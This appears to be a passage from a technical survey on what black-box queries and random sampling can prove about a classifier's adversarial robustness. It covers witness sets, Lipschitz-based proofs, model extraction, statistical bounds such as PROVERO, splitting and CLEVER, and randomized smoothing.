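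In this definition, only the choice of examples is random. For each sampled example, the certifier must still determine whether a violation exists anywhere in the surrounding region, as in robustness certification.

If the allowed perturbations in the plane form an l1 ball of radius 1, the ball is a diamond whose four corners lie one unit from the centre along the axes. When a classifier's boundary is a straight line and all four corners have the same label as the centre, the whole diamond lies on one side of the line. Five queries per example, one at the centre and one at each corner, therefore determine exactly whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. By a standard bound on sampling error, 738 examples and 3,690 queries are enough to estimate the robust loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

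If the region is a disc (an l2 ball), the same class is not certifiable. Across all possible sequences of answers, a deterministic certifier with a budget of q queries can ask about fewer than 2^q different points. Only finitely many tangents to the circle pass through any of those points. Any other tangent can be shifted very slightly inwards or outwards without changing a label the certifier could see. The certifier therefore sees the same labels whether the line cuts a sliver off the disc or misses it. Ashtiani and colleagues prove the result differently, also for deterministic certifiers only, and leave randomised ones to future work.

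The impossibility depends on the sliver being arbitrarily thin, so Ashtiani and colleagues also define a tolerant version. The certifier may give either answer when the only violations lie between radius 1 and radius 1 + γ. It queries the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. If all the corners have the centre's label, the inner disc is safe, and any corner with a different label is a violation within the outer disc. The number of corners grows like 1/√γ. A tolerance of 1% takes 23 corners, and 0.01% takes 223.

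Even with tolerance, some classes are impossible to certify with a finite number of queries, including some that are very easy to learn. Suppose each classifier assigns label 1 to a single point of the plane and label 0 to everything else. Whatever points the certifier queries, the point labelled 1 may be one it hasn't queried, either inside the inner disc or outside the outer one. Yet the VC dimension of this class, the standard measure of how many examples it takes to learn a class, is only 1.

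### Witness sets

The successful cases all have what Ashtiani and colleagues call a witness set. This is a set of points, chosen for a given input, whose labels determine for every classifier in the class whether the region contains a change of label. The centre and corners of the diamond are a witness set for half-planes.

Each classifier labels some part of the region, possibly empty, differently from the centre. If every non-empty part of this kind contains one of finitely many smallest parts, then the centre and one point from each smallest part form a finite witness set. For half-planes and the diamond, the smallest parts are the four corners. For the disc, every point on the circle is a smallest part, since a line can touch the disc at that point alone. For the class of single points, every point of the region except the centre is a smallest part.

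As with the single points, a finite number of queries cannot prove that a ReLU network of unrestricted size gives the same label throughout a ball, because the network can have a bump that changes the label only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of any input.

A finite witness set may also be too large to use. A hypercube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, and a flat boundary can separate any one corner from all the others. Checking a linear classifier by its labels at the corners therefore takes 2^784 queries, or about 10^236, for a 28 × 28 pixel MNIST image.

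### Attacks need fewer queries than proofs

A single query can confirm a counterexample, so an attacker can succeed in cases where no certifier can. The exception is a perfect adversary, Ashtiani and colleagues' term for an attacker that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. If a perfect adversary makes the same queries regardless of the answers, those queries form a witness set. They also show that, under certain conditions on the class, a perfect adversary that needs few queries per example makes robust classifiers easy to learn.

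In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) count the queries an attacker needs to do half as much damage as someone who knows the classifier exactly. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training method and the data distribution, but not the training examples. Each query returns one of two labels, so q queries can lead to at most 2^q plans of attack. If no single plan works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time.

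Classifiers with less predictable boundaries are therefore harder to attack this way. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, Głuch and Urbanke construct a task where the number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of training examples. For networks with quadratic activations on another artificial task, their lower bound on queries grows in proportion to the input dimension. These classifiers are still not robust, because adversarial examples exist and an attacker with enough queries will find them.

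### A known rate of change

The bumps in the earlier arguments have to be steep. In the randomised argument, a million cells in the small network's ball are each 0.002 wide, so a bump that changes the prediction where the margin is 2.5 has to do so within a distance of 0.001. That requires a slope of 2,500, so a known limit on the network's slope below 2,500 rules out such a bump.

Suppose the margin has a known Lipschitz constant K in the l-infinity norm, as in the certificates from a known rate of change described earlier. After queries at q_1, …, q_n, the lowest margin that any such model could have at x is

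the largest of m(q_i) − K‖x − q_i‖, over all i.

The queries prove the property exactly when the formula is positive throughout the ball. If it is zero or negative somewhere, the formula itself defines a function that fits the answers, has Lipschitz constant K and fails there. Each query certifies a smaller ball of half-width m(q_i)/K around itself, so a proof requires these smaller balls to cover the original one.

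For the small network, the query at the centre is enough to certify the whole ball with the best constant, K = 2, but not with the looser K = 4. With K = 4, a grid of 5 × 5 queries completes the proof. The lowest margin on the grid is 0.9, and every input in the ball is within 0.2 of a grid point, so the margin is at least 0.9 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.1 everywhere in the ball. This proof is deterministic and uses only 25 queries, but it needs a separate guarantee that K is valid. Queries can show that a proposed K is too small, but they can't prove that it is large enough.

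In high dimensions, a small drop in the margin can raise the number of queries this method needs from one to more than anyone could run. If the margin at the centre is greater than Kw, where w is the ball's half-width, one query is enough. If no query returns a margin above Kw, each query can certify at most one corner of the ball, because the corners are at least 2w apart, so the proof needs at least 2^d queries. For an MNIST image, 2^d is about 10^236, which is also the number of cells needed to cover the ball with two cells per axis.

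Choosing the queries more cleverly does not avoid this growth in the worst case. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) proves this for the related problem of finding a function's minimum to within ε. If covering the domain takes N balls of radius ε/K, a grid solves the problem with N queries, and every method needs at least N − 1. The proof uses bumps with the maximum allowed slope.

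Benning also shows that returning the gradient with each query doesn't help, because the function can be flat at every queried point. Limiting how fast the gradient changes helps, but only halves the exponent, from d to d/2. Malherbe and Vayatis state the same difficulty as a rate. The best method's error after n queries shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving the error takes about 2^d times as many queries.

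These are worst cases, and an adaptive method can do better on a particular function. Malherbe and Vayatis's algorithm LIPO draws candidate points at random and queries only those where the known constant still allows a value at least as good as the best so far. For functions that fall away quickly from a single maximum, its error can shrink exponentially with the number of queries. But *LIPO+* (Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues, 2024) proves that LIPO quickly approaches purely random search as the dimension grows, with the proof checked in the proof assistant Lean.

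Sometimes the constant comes from how a system works. A quantum classifier transforms an input state and then measures it, and the measurement returns each label with some probability. If the transformation is unitary, as in an ideal quantum circuit, it preserves the distance between states, so it can't amplify a small change to the input. *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (Guan and Huang, 2026) uses this property to certify a radius around an input without knowing the circuit.

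In Guan and Huang's four-class example, the two most likely labels have probabilities of 0.349 and 0.240. Trace distance is a standard measure of how far apart two states are, and moving the input by a trace distance of D changes each probability by at most D. The prediction therefore stays the same for any D below half the gap between the two probabilities, about 0.054. Their bound also uses the details of the measurement and can be tighter. The guarantee is probabilistic only because they must estimate the probabilities from a finite number of runs.

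Randomized smoothing also obtains a limit of this kind by construction, since averaging over random noise restricts how fast the class probabilities can change.

### Recovering the model

Queries can identify a model completely if it is simple enough, for example if every class score is an affine function of the input, a·x + c. One query at the centre and one a step away along each coordinate then give all the coefficients, and the formula used in linear relaxation gives the exact minimum of the margin. This takes d + 1 queries, or 785 for an MNIST image, compared with 10^236 for the corner method, which uses only labels. The assumption that the scores are affine again has to come from outside the queries, because one more query could refute it but no finite number could confirm it.

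A ReLU network is affine in pieces, and the boundaries between the pieces carry information about its weights. Several papers use this to recover networks from queries:

- *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) recovers the function computed by a two-layer network exactly, with a chosen probability, from a number of queries roughly proportional to the input dimension times the number of hidden units.
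- *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) extends recovery to deep networks that satisfy an assumption about their linear pieces, up to changes in the weights that leave the function the same.
- *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) needs only a polynomial number of queries for shallow networks whose weights avoid certain coincidences. A tiny random change to the weights is almost always enough to remove those coincidences.

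After a successful recovery, the customer can run a white-box verifier on the copy. Certification therefore depends on how much a person knows about the model, whichever kind of access they start with, and queries can sometimes reveal the whole model.

These guarantees exclude some networks, though. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) points out that no bounded number of queries can recover all the weights unless the neurons' weights are assumed to be well separated. Two almost identical neurons with opposite signs cancel nearly everywhere, so a query can detect them only if it lands in the narrow region where they don't cancel.

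A certificate does not require recovering the weights, because an accurate copy of the function is enough. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows that even obtaining such a copy can take infeasibly many queries when the architecture is known and the weights are bounded. One example is the class of networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 neurons, and no weight larger than 2 in absolute value. Any method that can approximate every such network to within 1/1024 at every input needs about 10^160 queries or more. The proof, which covers adaptive and randomised methods, again places a bump between the queries, this time one that a network of the given size can produce.

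Accuracy on average takes far fewer samples, and the number needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. Berner and colleagues saw the difference in ordinary training. In one experiment, a network trained to imitate another from 100 samples had a largest error about seven times its root-mean-square error, because the original network's output spiked between the samples.

If the weights are bounded, a finite number of queries can be enough in principle. Bounded weights imply a Lipschitz constant for the network, so querying a fine enough grid gives a proof whenever the margin is positive on the whole ball. In general, though, this takes far too many queries. The lower bound concerns the hardest networks in the class, so it doesn't rule out fast recovery of typical ones.

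### When must the certificate be probabilistic?

Queries prove a property of the whole ball exactly when every model that fits both the answers and the prior knowledge has that property. This condition can be met when the model is known to be affine or has a small known Lipschitz constant, so query-only methods are not always limited to probabilistic certificates.

Queries can provide a proof without any assumption about the model's shape if there are finitely many inputs. Images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels. A half-width of 8/255 then allows at most 17 levels per value, so a ball that varies a single colour pixel contains at most 17³ = 4,913 images. Querying all of them is a proof if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. This proof also covers the deployed program's rounding errors, which most white-box proofs don't. But varying all 784 values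 of an MNIST image would require up to about 10^965 queries.

A finite number of queries cannot certify a whole input ball when the inputs are continuous and nothing limits how sharply the model can change between queries. If the available assumptions make a proof possible but require an exponential number of queries, the proof is still impractical. Most large networks behind an API fall into one of these two cases, because the customer has either no guaranteed Lipschitz constant or one too large to help.

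In that situation, a probabilistic guarantee has to allow both a chance of being wrong and a share of the ball where the property fails. The randomised argument showed that a confidence level alone is not enough, because a certificate for every input would still fail on a model with a small enough bump. Allowing exceptions on a share of the ball is not enough either if the queries are deterministic. After any fixed list of queries, a model could break the property everywhere except in tiny neighbourhoods of the queried inputs, so the answers wouldn't prove it for even 1% of the ball. Random queries help because a model that fails on a large share of the ball is unlikely to pass many independent draws. They can therefore support a bound, at a stated confidence, on the fraction of the ball that violates the property.

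## What can random samples prove about a ball?

Independent random samples can put an upper limit on the fraction of the ball that violates the property, at a confidence level chosen in advance. This method works for any model that returns an answer.

### The basic guarantee

Let p be the violating fraction under some distribution over the ball. One random input satisfies the property with probability 1 − p, so N independent inputs all satisfy it with probability (1 − p)^N. Suppose a tester claims that the violating fraction is at most ε whenever all N samples pass. This claim is false only if p is greater than ε, and in that case the samples all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. To keep this probability at or below a chosen risk δ, the tester needs

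N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is about ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small.

For a fraction of 0.001 at 95% confidence, this gives 2,995 samples. Conversely, N clean samples bound the fraction by about ln(1/δ)/N, or roughly 3/N at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the number of samples only from 2,995 to 6,905, but dividing ε by ten multiplies N by ten.

To see the rule at work on a false property, lower the score of class A in the small network from 2.5 to 1.9, so that the margin is

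m = 1.9 − h1 − h2.

On the ball with centre (0, 0) and half-width 1, the minimum is now −0.1. The violating inputs fill the strip where x1 is at least 0.95, plus a tiny triangle next to it in each right-hand corner. Their total area is 0.1025, which is 2.6% of the ball's area of 4. The probability that 100 uniform samples all miss this region is 0.974^100, or about 7%.

After such a clean run, the rule gives an upper bound on the fraction of 2.95% at 95% confidence, which is true, and 2.3% at 90% confidence, which is false. A tester who always uses 90% confidence would make this false claim in about 7% of runs, within the permitted 10%. Neither bound proves that the property holds on the whole ball.

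The tester also has to fix N beforehand and report every run. Someone who throws away failed runs and starts again will get a clean set of 100 samples after about 13 tries on average. The model must not change between queries, and its answers must not depend on earlier queries. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* that this still allows networks that use randomness internally.

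### Why the dimension does not enter

The number of samples N does not depend on the input dimension, although a proof from a known Lipschitz constant could take 10^236 queries for an MNIST image. Each sample is like a coin toss that comes up "violation" with probability p, and the number of tosses needed to estimate p is the same however the outcomes are produced. The dimension matters for finding the worst input, but the sampling bound gives no guarantee about that input.

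In high dimensions the two can be very far apart. Take a linear classifier with 784 inputs whose margin is

m = 0.1 − 2 × (average of x_1, …, x_784),

where x_i is the change to pixel i, and let the half-width be 0.1. Increasing every pixel by slightly more than 0.05 makes the margin negative. But independent random changes mostly cancel, so their average stays close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the average reaches 0.05 with probability at most e^(−98), which is less than 1 in 10^42. No feasible number of uniform samples would reveal a violation, and one step along the gradient finds one.

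### When some samples fail

A single violation disproves the property, but the tester may still want to bound how common violations are. If k of N samples fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact distribution of the count instead. It is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer violations in N samples equals δ. For k = 0, this condition is (1 − p)^N = δ, which gives the basic guarantee again.

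Suppose 1,000 uniform samples on the changed network contain 26 violations. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's upper bound on the violating fraction is 6.5%, and Clopper–Pearson's is 3.6%. The bounds differ by a larger factor when violations are rarer. For 2,995 samples with no violations, Hoeffding gives 2.2% and Clopper–Pearson 0.1%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because the term it adds to the observed fraction must be large enough for fractions near one half, where counts vary most. Hoeffding's formula is easier to calculate, but for small fractions it needs many more samples to reach the same bound.

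### Rare violations

Plain sampling needs about 1/p draws to see one violation, which is too many if p is, say, 10^−12. Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s for estimating the probability of rare events. It approaches the violations in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and sort them by margin.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the cut-off.
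3. Copy these inputs at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, undoing any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the cut-off.
4. Repeat from the sorting step until the cut-off reaches zero.

Each full stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 30% of the inputs have a margin of zero or less after six full stages, the estimate is 0.1^6 × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. If there are no violations, the cut-off may never reach zero, so the procedure stops and returns zero once the running estimate falls below a preset minimum.

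Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already determined whether each of 500 properties of the network held, and 172 did not. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no counterexample for eight of the false properties, while splitting found counterexamples for all 172. Splitting also took about 3 seconds per property, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. By the basic guarantee, if 10 billion draws contain no counterexample, the violating fraction is below 3 in 10 billion at 95% confidence. This bound may well be true for the eight properties that plain sampling missed, even though those properties are false.

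Splitting gives an estimate without a guaranteed confidence level. The estimate would be unbiased if every stage sampled perfectly from the inputs below the cut-off, but the random steps only approximate this and can miss a violating region far from the surviving inputs. The evidence for its accuracy comes from experiments, in which repeated runs agreed closely with one another, and with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough to compare, including on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. The number of steps needed still depends on the input dimension, since CIFAR-10 images needed more steps per stage than the smaller MNIST images for similar accuracy. The method also needs the model's scores, because labels alone don't show which inputs are close to a violation.

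Measuring how common violations are can reveal changes that a yes-or-no verdict misses. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network during training intended to make it robust on balls of half-width 0.1. Violations became rarer on balls of half-width 0.2, but on balls of half-width 0.3 they started to become more common again after about 20 passes through the data. Computing the white-box bounds used in that training ran out of memory at both larger sizes.

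### Stopping early

Often the tester only needs to know whether the violating fraction is below some threshold θ. Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO to answer this question. It uses fewer samples when the true fraction is far from the threshold. The user sets θ, a tolerance η and a risk δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO answers "yes" if the fraction is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. If the fraction is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable, so a "yes" supports only a bound of θ + η.

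The simple approach estimates the fraction to within η/2 and compares. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this takes 55 million samples by the bound that Baluta and colleagues use. PROVERO asks easier questions first. By their formula, telling a fraction of at most a from one above b takes

(√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² × ln(1/δ)

samples. Separating 0.1 from 0.101 at a 1% risk takes about 4.6 million, but separating 0.15 from 0.25 takes only 875. A fraction above 0.25 is certainly above 0.101, so a clear result on the easier question settles the harder one. PROVERO starts with wide gaps on both sides of the threshold and halves them until one test is decisive. It divides the risk δ among all the tests it might run, so stopping early doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the true fraction is 0.3, it needs 4,246 samples instead of 55 million.

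On 33 MNIST networks, with θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per image. The basic rule reaches the same bound of 0.0011 with 4,185 samples, none of which violate the property. But it fails if one sample does, even when the true fraction of violations is well below the bound. With the additional samples, PROVERO can accept such networks and reject bad ones with a known risk of error.

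Baluta and colleagues also ran PROVERO on five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. It finished within 2,000 seconds per image and gave a definite answer in more than 98% of cases. ERAN, a leading white-box verifier at the time, timed out on all five networks. White-box verifiers have since improved, as the VGG-16 results in the 2026 competition show, but they still need access to the network's weights.

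### Learning a simpler model from the samples

Samples can also support a statement about the margin's values, not just how often it is positive. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) introduces DeepPAC, which fits an affine function to the network's outputs in the ball, along with a limit on the error. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with a stated confidence, the network stays within that limit of the affine function on all but a small fraction of inputs.

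For the original small network, with m = 2.5 − h1 − h2, the best affine fit on the ball is 2 − x1, with an error of at most 0.5. The minimum of 2 − x1 is 1, so subtracting the error gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is the exact minimum of m. But a fit to random samples will usually give an error limit slightly below 0.5, because none of the samples lie exactly on the edge of the square. In a thin region near the edge, the network's output then differs from the fit by more than that limit. So the conclusion about the network excludes a small share of the ball, even though the affine formula covers every input.

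DeepPAC relies on scenario optimisation, which solves an optimisation problem using only sampled constraints. By a standard theorem in that field, (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k) samples are enough when the problem has k unknown numbers. Here k grows with the input dimension, because an affine function has one coefficient per input. With 784 inputs, the coefficients, the constant term and an error limit make 786 unknowns, so a fraction ε = 0.001 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes about 1.6 million samples. The basic rule needs 2,995 because it doesn't fit a function.

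*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by testing the fitted model on fresh samples. The paper studies segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. One of these networks takes street photographs of 720 × 960 pixels and outputs 12 scores per pixel, or over 8 million numbers. A separate guarantee for each pixel would be of little use, because the risks add up over 691,200 pixels.

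Their method first runs the network on 4,000 random perturbations of the image. It compresses the outputs to fewer dimensions and forms their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. The network's output on a new perturbation will usually lie somewhat outside this region, so the method draws another 8,000 perturbations and measures how far outside each output falls. It then enlarges the region by the second-largest of these 8,000 distances.

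With 99.7% confidence, the enlarged region then contains the network's whole output for at least 99.9% of perturbations. The confidence comes from a calculation like the one for clean samples. The guarantee fails only if at most one of the 8,000 errors falls in the top 0.1% of the error distribution, which has probability 0.999^8000 + 8000 × 0.001 × 0.999^7999, or 0.3%. The argument works for any distribution of errors, but it needs fresh samples because the first 4,000 outputs lie close to the region by construction.

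The method labels a pixel robust if its predicted class scores higher than every other class throughout the enlarged region. The guarantee covers all such pixels together.

| Images | Network parameters | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 5.6 minutes |
| Eye scans | 5.5 million | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes | 12.5 million | 18.3 minutes |

These experiments included perturbations of entire images. An earlier version of the method by the same group trained a small ReLU network as the simpler model and bounded it with the white-box verifier NNV, which ran out of time or memory on perturbations this large. The new guarantee is still about random perturbations, so a pixel that the method labels robust may change class under the remaining 0.1% of them.

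### Estimates without a confidence level

SobolBox, which came twelfth in the 2026 competition, returns "proved" after a search that provides no numerical guarantee. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the tool first evaluates the network on a Sobol sequence, a list of points designed to cover a box evenly. If none of them is a counterexample, it runs optimisers from the points with the most extreme outputs to push the outputs lower and higher. It also searches near the optima for violations. Finally, it returns "proved" if no output between the lowest and highest values found would violate the property.

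SobolBox's answer is unsound, as Ladner and colleagues state, because the true range of outputs can be wider than the range it has found. They call the answer "high-confidence" but give no δ. The formulas above don't apply to Sobol points or to the points an optimiser visits, because neither are independent random draws. The search may well be better at finding violations than uniform sampling. On the 784-input classifier above, an optimiser would follow the slope to a counterexample almost at once. But to give a δ for a search that finds no violation, the tool would also have to draw independent samples.

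*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces CLEVER, which estimates the radius m(x0)/K described earlier. K is a local Lipschitz constant, and the region where it is valid must contain the resulting ball. For l-infinity balls, K is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives of the margin anywhere in the region. CLEVER samples this sum at random inputs and uses extreme value theory to estimate its maximum.

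CLEVER samples inputs in batches, for example 100 batches of 200, and records the largest value in each batch. Under general conditions, maxima of large batches approximately follow one of three families of distributions. Only one of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull to the batch maxima and uses its upper limit as the estimate of K. This limit can exceed every sampled value, so the estimate makes some allowance for steeper places the samples missed.

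For the changed small network, the sum of absolute derivatives is 2 on three quarters of the ball and 0 on the rest. Practically every batch therefore has a maximum of 2, which gives a radius of 1.9/2 = 0.95, the exact distance at which the prediction first changes. The method works here because the steepest slope covers most of the ball, unlike the steep slopes of the bumps in the impossibility argument, which occupy a region too small to sample.

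Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a simple example of such a failure and objects more generally that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The example adds a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The new network has nearly the same adversarial examples as the old one, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradients CLEVER samples are therefore all zero, and it rates the network as highly robust. A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory doesn't strictly apply to it, but Goodfellow makes the constant finite by replacing the jumps with very steep ramps. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance that a sample lands on one arbitrarily small. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect, and CLEVER gives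 no warning.

The developers, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intend the score for designers who know how their network processes an input. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the staircase left the input unchanged, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had used to break defences. The developers tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. For changes to the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 (in Euclidean distance) for the plain network, 0.102 when they reduced the input's colour depth, and 0.115 when they compressed it as a JPEG. The masking no longer inflated the score, and the scores stayed below the attack's upper bound, which averaged 0.206.

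This reply addresses a staircase that the evaluator knows about. It doesn't bound the gradient between samples, and it offers little to someone who can only query the model and can't remove a hidden staircase. Dhurandhar and colleagues add that CLEVER's theory is only asymptotic, meaning that it describes the limit as the number of samples grows, and that CLEVER can't serve as a query-only method because it needs gradients.

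### Does a small fraction matter when an adversary picks the input?

Baluta and colleagues give two reasons to care about the violating fraction, despite an objection they raise themselves. An adversary uses the weakest point, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example might seem to be all that matters.

One reason to care about the fraction of the ball that is adversarial is that some defences depend on it. Randomized smoothing uses the model's most frequent answer under noise, so a model with a few adversarial examples very close to the input can be a better starting point than one whose adversarial examples are further away but fill most of the ball. This justifies using the fraction to build a defence, but a small fraction doesn't make the original model safe to deploy without smoothing.

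Their other reason is empirical. For each image, they compared the largest perturbation at which PROVERO still certified a fraction of about 0.001 with the smallest perturbation at which an attack succeeded. Across 38 networks, with 25 images each, the average correlation was 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for a second attack. For PGD, the correlation for individual networks ranged from 0.58 to 0.98.

The two distances can be highly correlated and still far apart, as the linear classifier shows. Its prediction can change at a half-width of 0.05, but the violating fraction doesn't reach 0.001 until a half-width of about 0.78. Both distances are proportional to the margin at the centre, so across images with different margins they would correlate perfectly while differing by a factor of almost 16. The fraction may therefore help rank images by how hard they are to attack, but it can't show how large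 a perturbation is safe. For a network with a planted counterexample, even the ranking could be wrong.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that if there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. They also note that their splitting method may miss counterexamples that are rarer than its preset minimum. In their experiment, splitting found violations that 10 billion random draws had missed, and it needed only the model's scores. An attacker who can query the model can run the same procedure, so the rarity of violations under uniform sampling is weak protection.

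The violating fraction is more useful when inputs arise by chance, but then the sampling distribution has to match the process that produces them. Uniform sampling changes every pixel independently, while a brighter lamp changes all of them together. In the linear example, brightening the whole image by slightly more than 0.05 flips the prediction, even though the violating fraction at a half-width of 0.1 is below 1 in 10^42. A tester who cares about lighting should therefore sample lighting changes. The basic guarantee also holds for that distribution, and 2,995 samples with no violations again bound the failure rate by 0.001 at 95% confidence.

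## How does randomized smoothing certify a radius from queries?

The sampling bounds described so far allow the property to fail on a small share of the ball. Randomized smoothing certifies the whole ball, but for a smoothed classifier instead of the model itself.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Earlier work had proved guarantees of this kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that Gaussian noise can guarantee. They start with any model that returns a class, called the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often under this noise.

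Suppose the base classifier returns class A with probability p when we add noise to x, and p is above 1/2. Then the smoothed classifier returns A at every input whose Euclidean (l2) distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at p = 0.84 and about 2.33 at p = 0.99.

To prove this, move the input from x to a point x′ at distance r, and look for the base classifier whose probability of answering A drops the most. The noise around x′ favours points further along the direction from x to x′. The worst base classifier therefore answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction and B on the side towards x′. To have probability p at x, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. At x′ it is closer by r, so the probability of A is

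Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above 1/2 exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The calculation is along a single line, so it doesn't involve the input dimension. The radius R is also the best possible given p, because the base classifier with the flat boundary has the same p and its smoothed prediction changes just beyond R.

In the small network, the bound is close to the actual distance at which the prediction changes. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 added to the input (0, 0), the network predicts A with probability 99.36%, so R is 0.5 × 2.49 = 1.245. The nearest point where the original network's prediction changes is (1.25, 0), at a distance of 1.25. The two distances are almost equal because the boundary there is a straight line perpendicular to the direction of the perturbation.

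With more than two classes, the full formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Most implementations replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler formula again but misses some certificates. For example, if p_A is 45% and p_B is 10%, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.58σ and the simpler one certifies none.

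### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from queries:

1. Query the model on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most frequent class.
2. Query it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p from the count, with a failure probability α of 0.001.
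4. If the lower bound is above 1/2, put it into the formula and return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the class that wins in step 1 may have appeared unusually often by chance, and reusing those copies would overstate p.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive class A. The lower bound on p is 98.90%, and Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. If 990 of only 1,000 copies receive class A, the observed share is still 99%, but the lower bound falls to 97.6% and the radius to 0.49.

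The number of noisy copies limits the radius even when every copy receives class A. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound on the probability of class A is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.993%, and the radius is 3.81σ. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and a radius of 5σ takes about 24 million.

The failure probability α applies to each input separately, so when all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are certified at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the share of images certified this way the approximate certified accuracy, though they found that correcting for false certificates makes a negligible difference when α is small.

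### Why the impossibility argument does not apply

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still give a different answer at points between the queries. Suppose we alter the small network so that it answers B in a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.1, 0). The network now has an adversarial example less than 0.1 from the origin. But noise with σ = 0.5 lands in the disc only about once in 5,000 draws, so p barely changes, and the smoothed classifier's certified radius shrinks from 1.245 to 1.240. The certificate still covers the disc, where the altered network disagrees with the smoothed classifier.

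To change the smoothed prediction at a point near x, we would have to alter the base classifier on a region where the noise often lands. Random samples would often land there too, so the estimate of p would fall.

Randomized smoothing also derives its certificate from a known rate of change. Cohen and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ in Euclidean distance, whatever the base classifier is. This constant follows from the noise that the customer adds. Dividing the value of Φ⁻¹(p) at x by the constant gives the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

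The certificate therefore covers every input in the ball, and the only randomness is in the estimate of p. But an application that uses the model's answer on the clean image has no guarantee.

### From a sphere to a hypercube

The certificates in earlier sections cover l-infinity balls, whereas Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean ball. A hypercube of half-width w in d dimensions has corners w√d from its centre, so a Euclidean ball of radius R covers a hypercube of half-width only R/√d. For the small network, the Euclidean radius of 1.245 covers a half-width of 0.88, compared with the exact half-width of 1.25 for the original network.

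The factor is much larger for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so a half-width of 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the same half-width requires a radius of 12.2. A radius of 0.5, the usual benchmark on ImageNet, covers a half-width of about a third of one brightness step.

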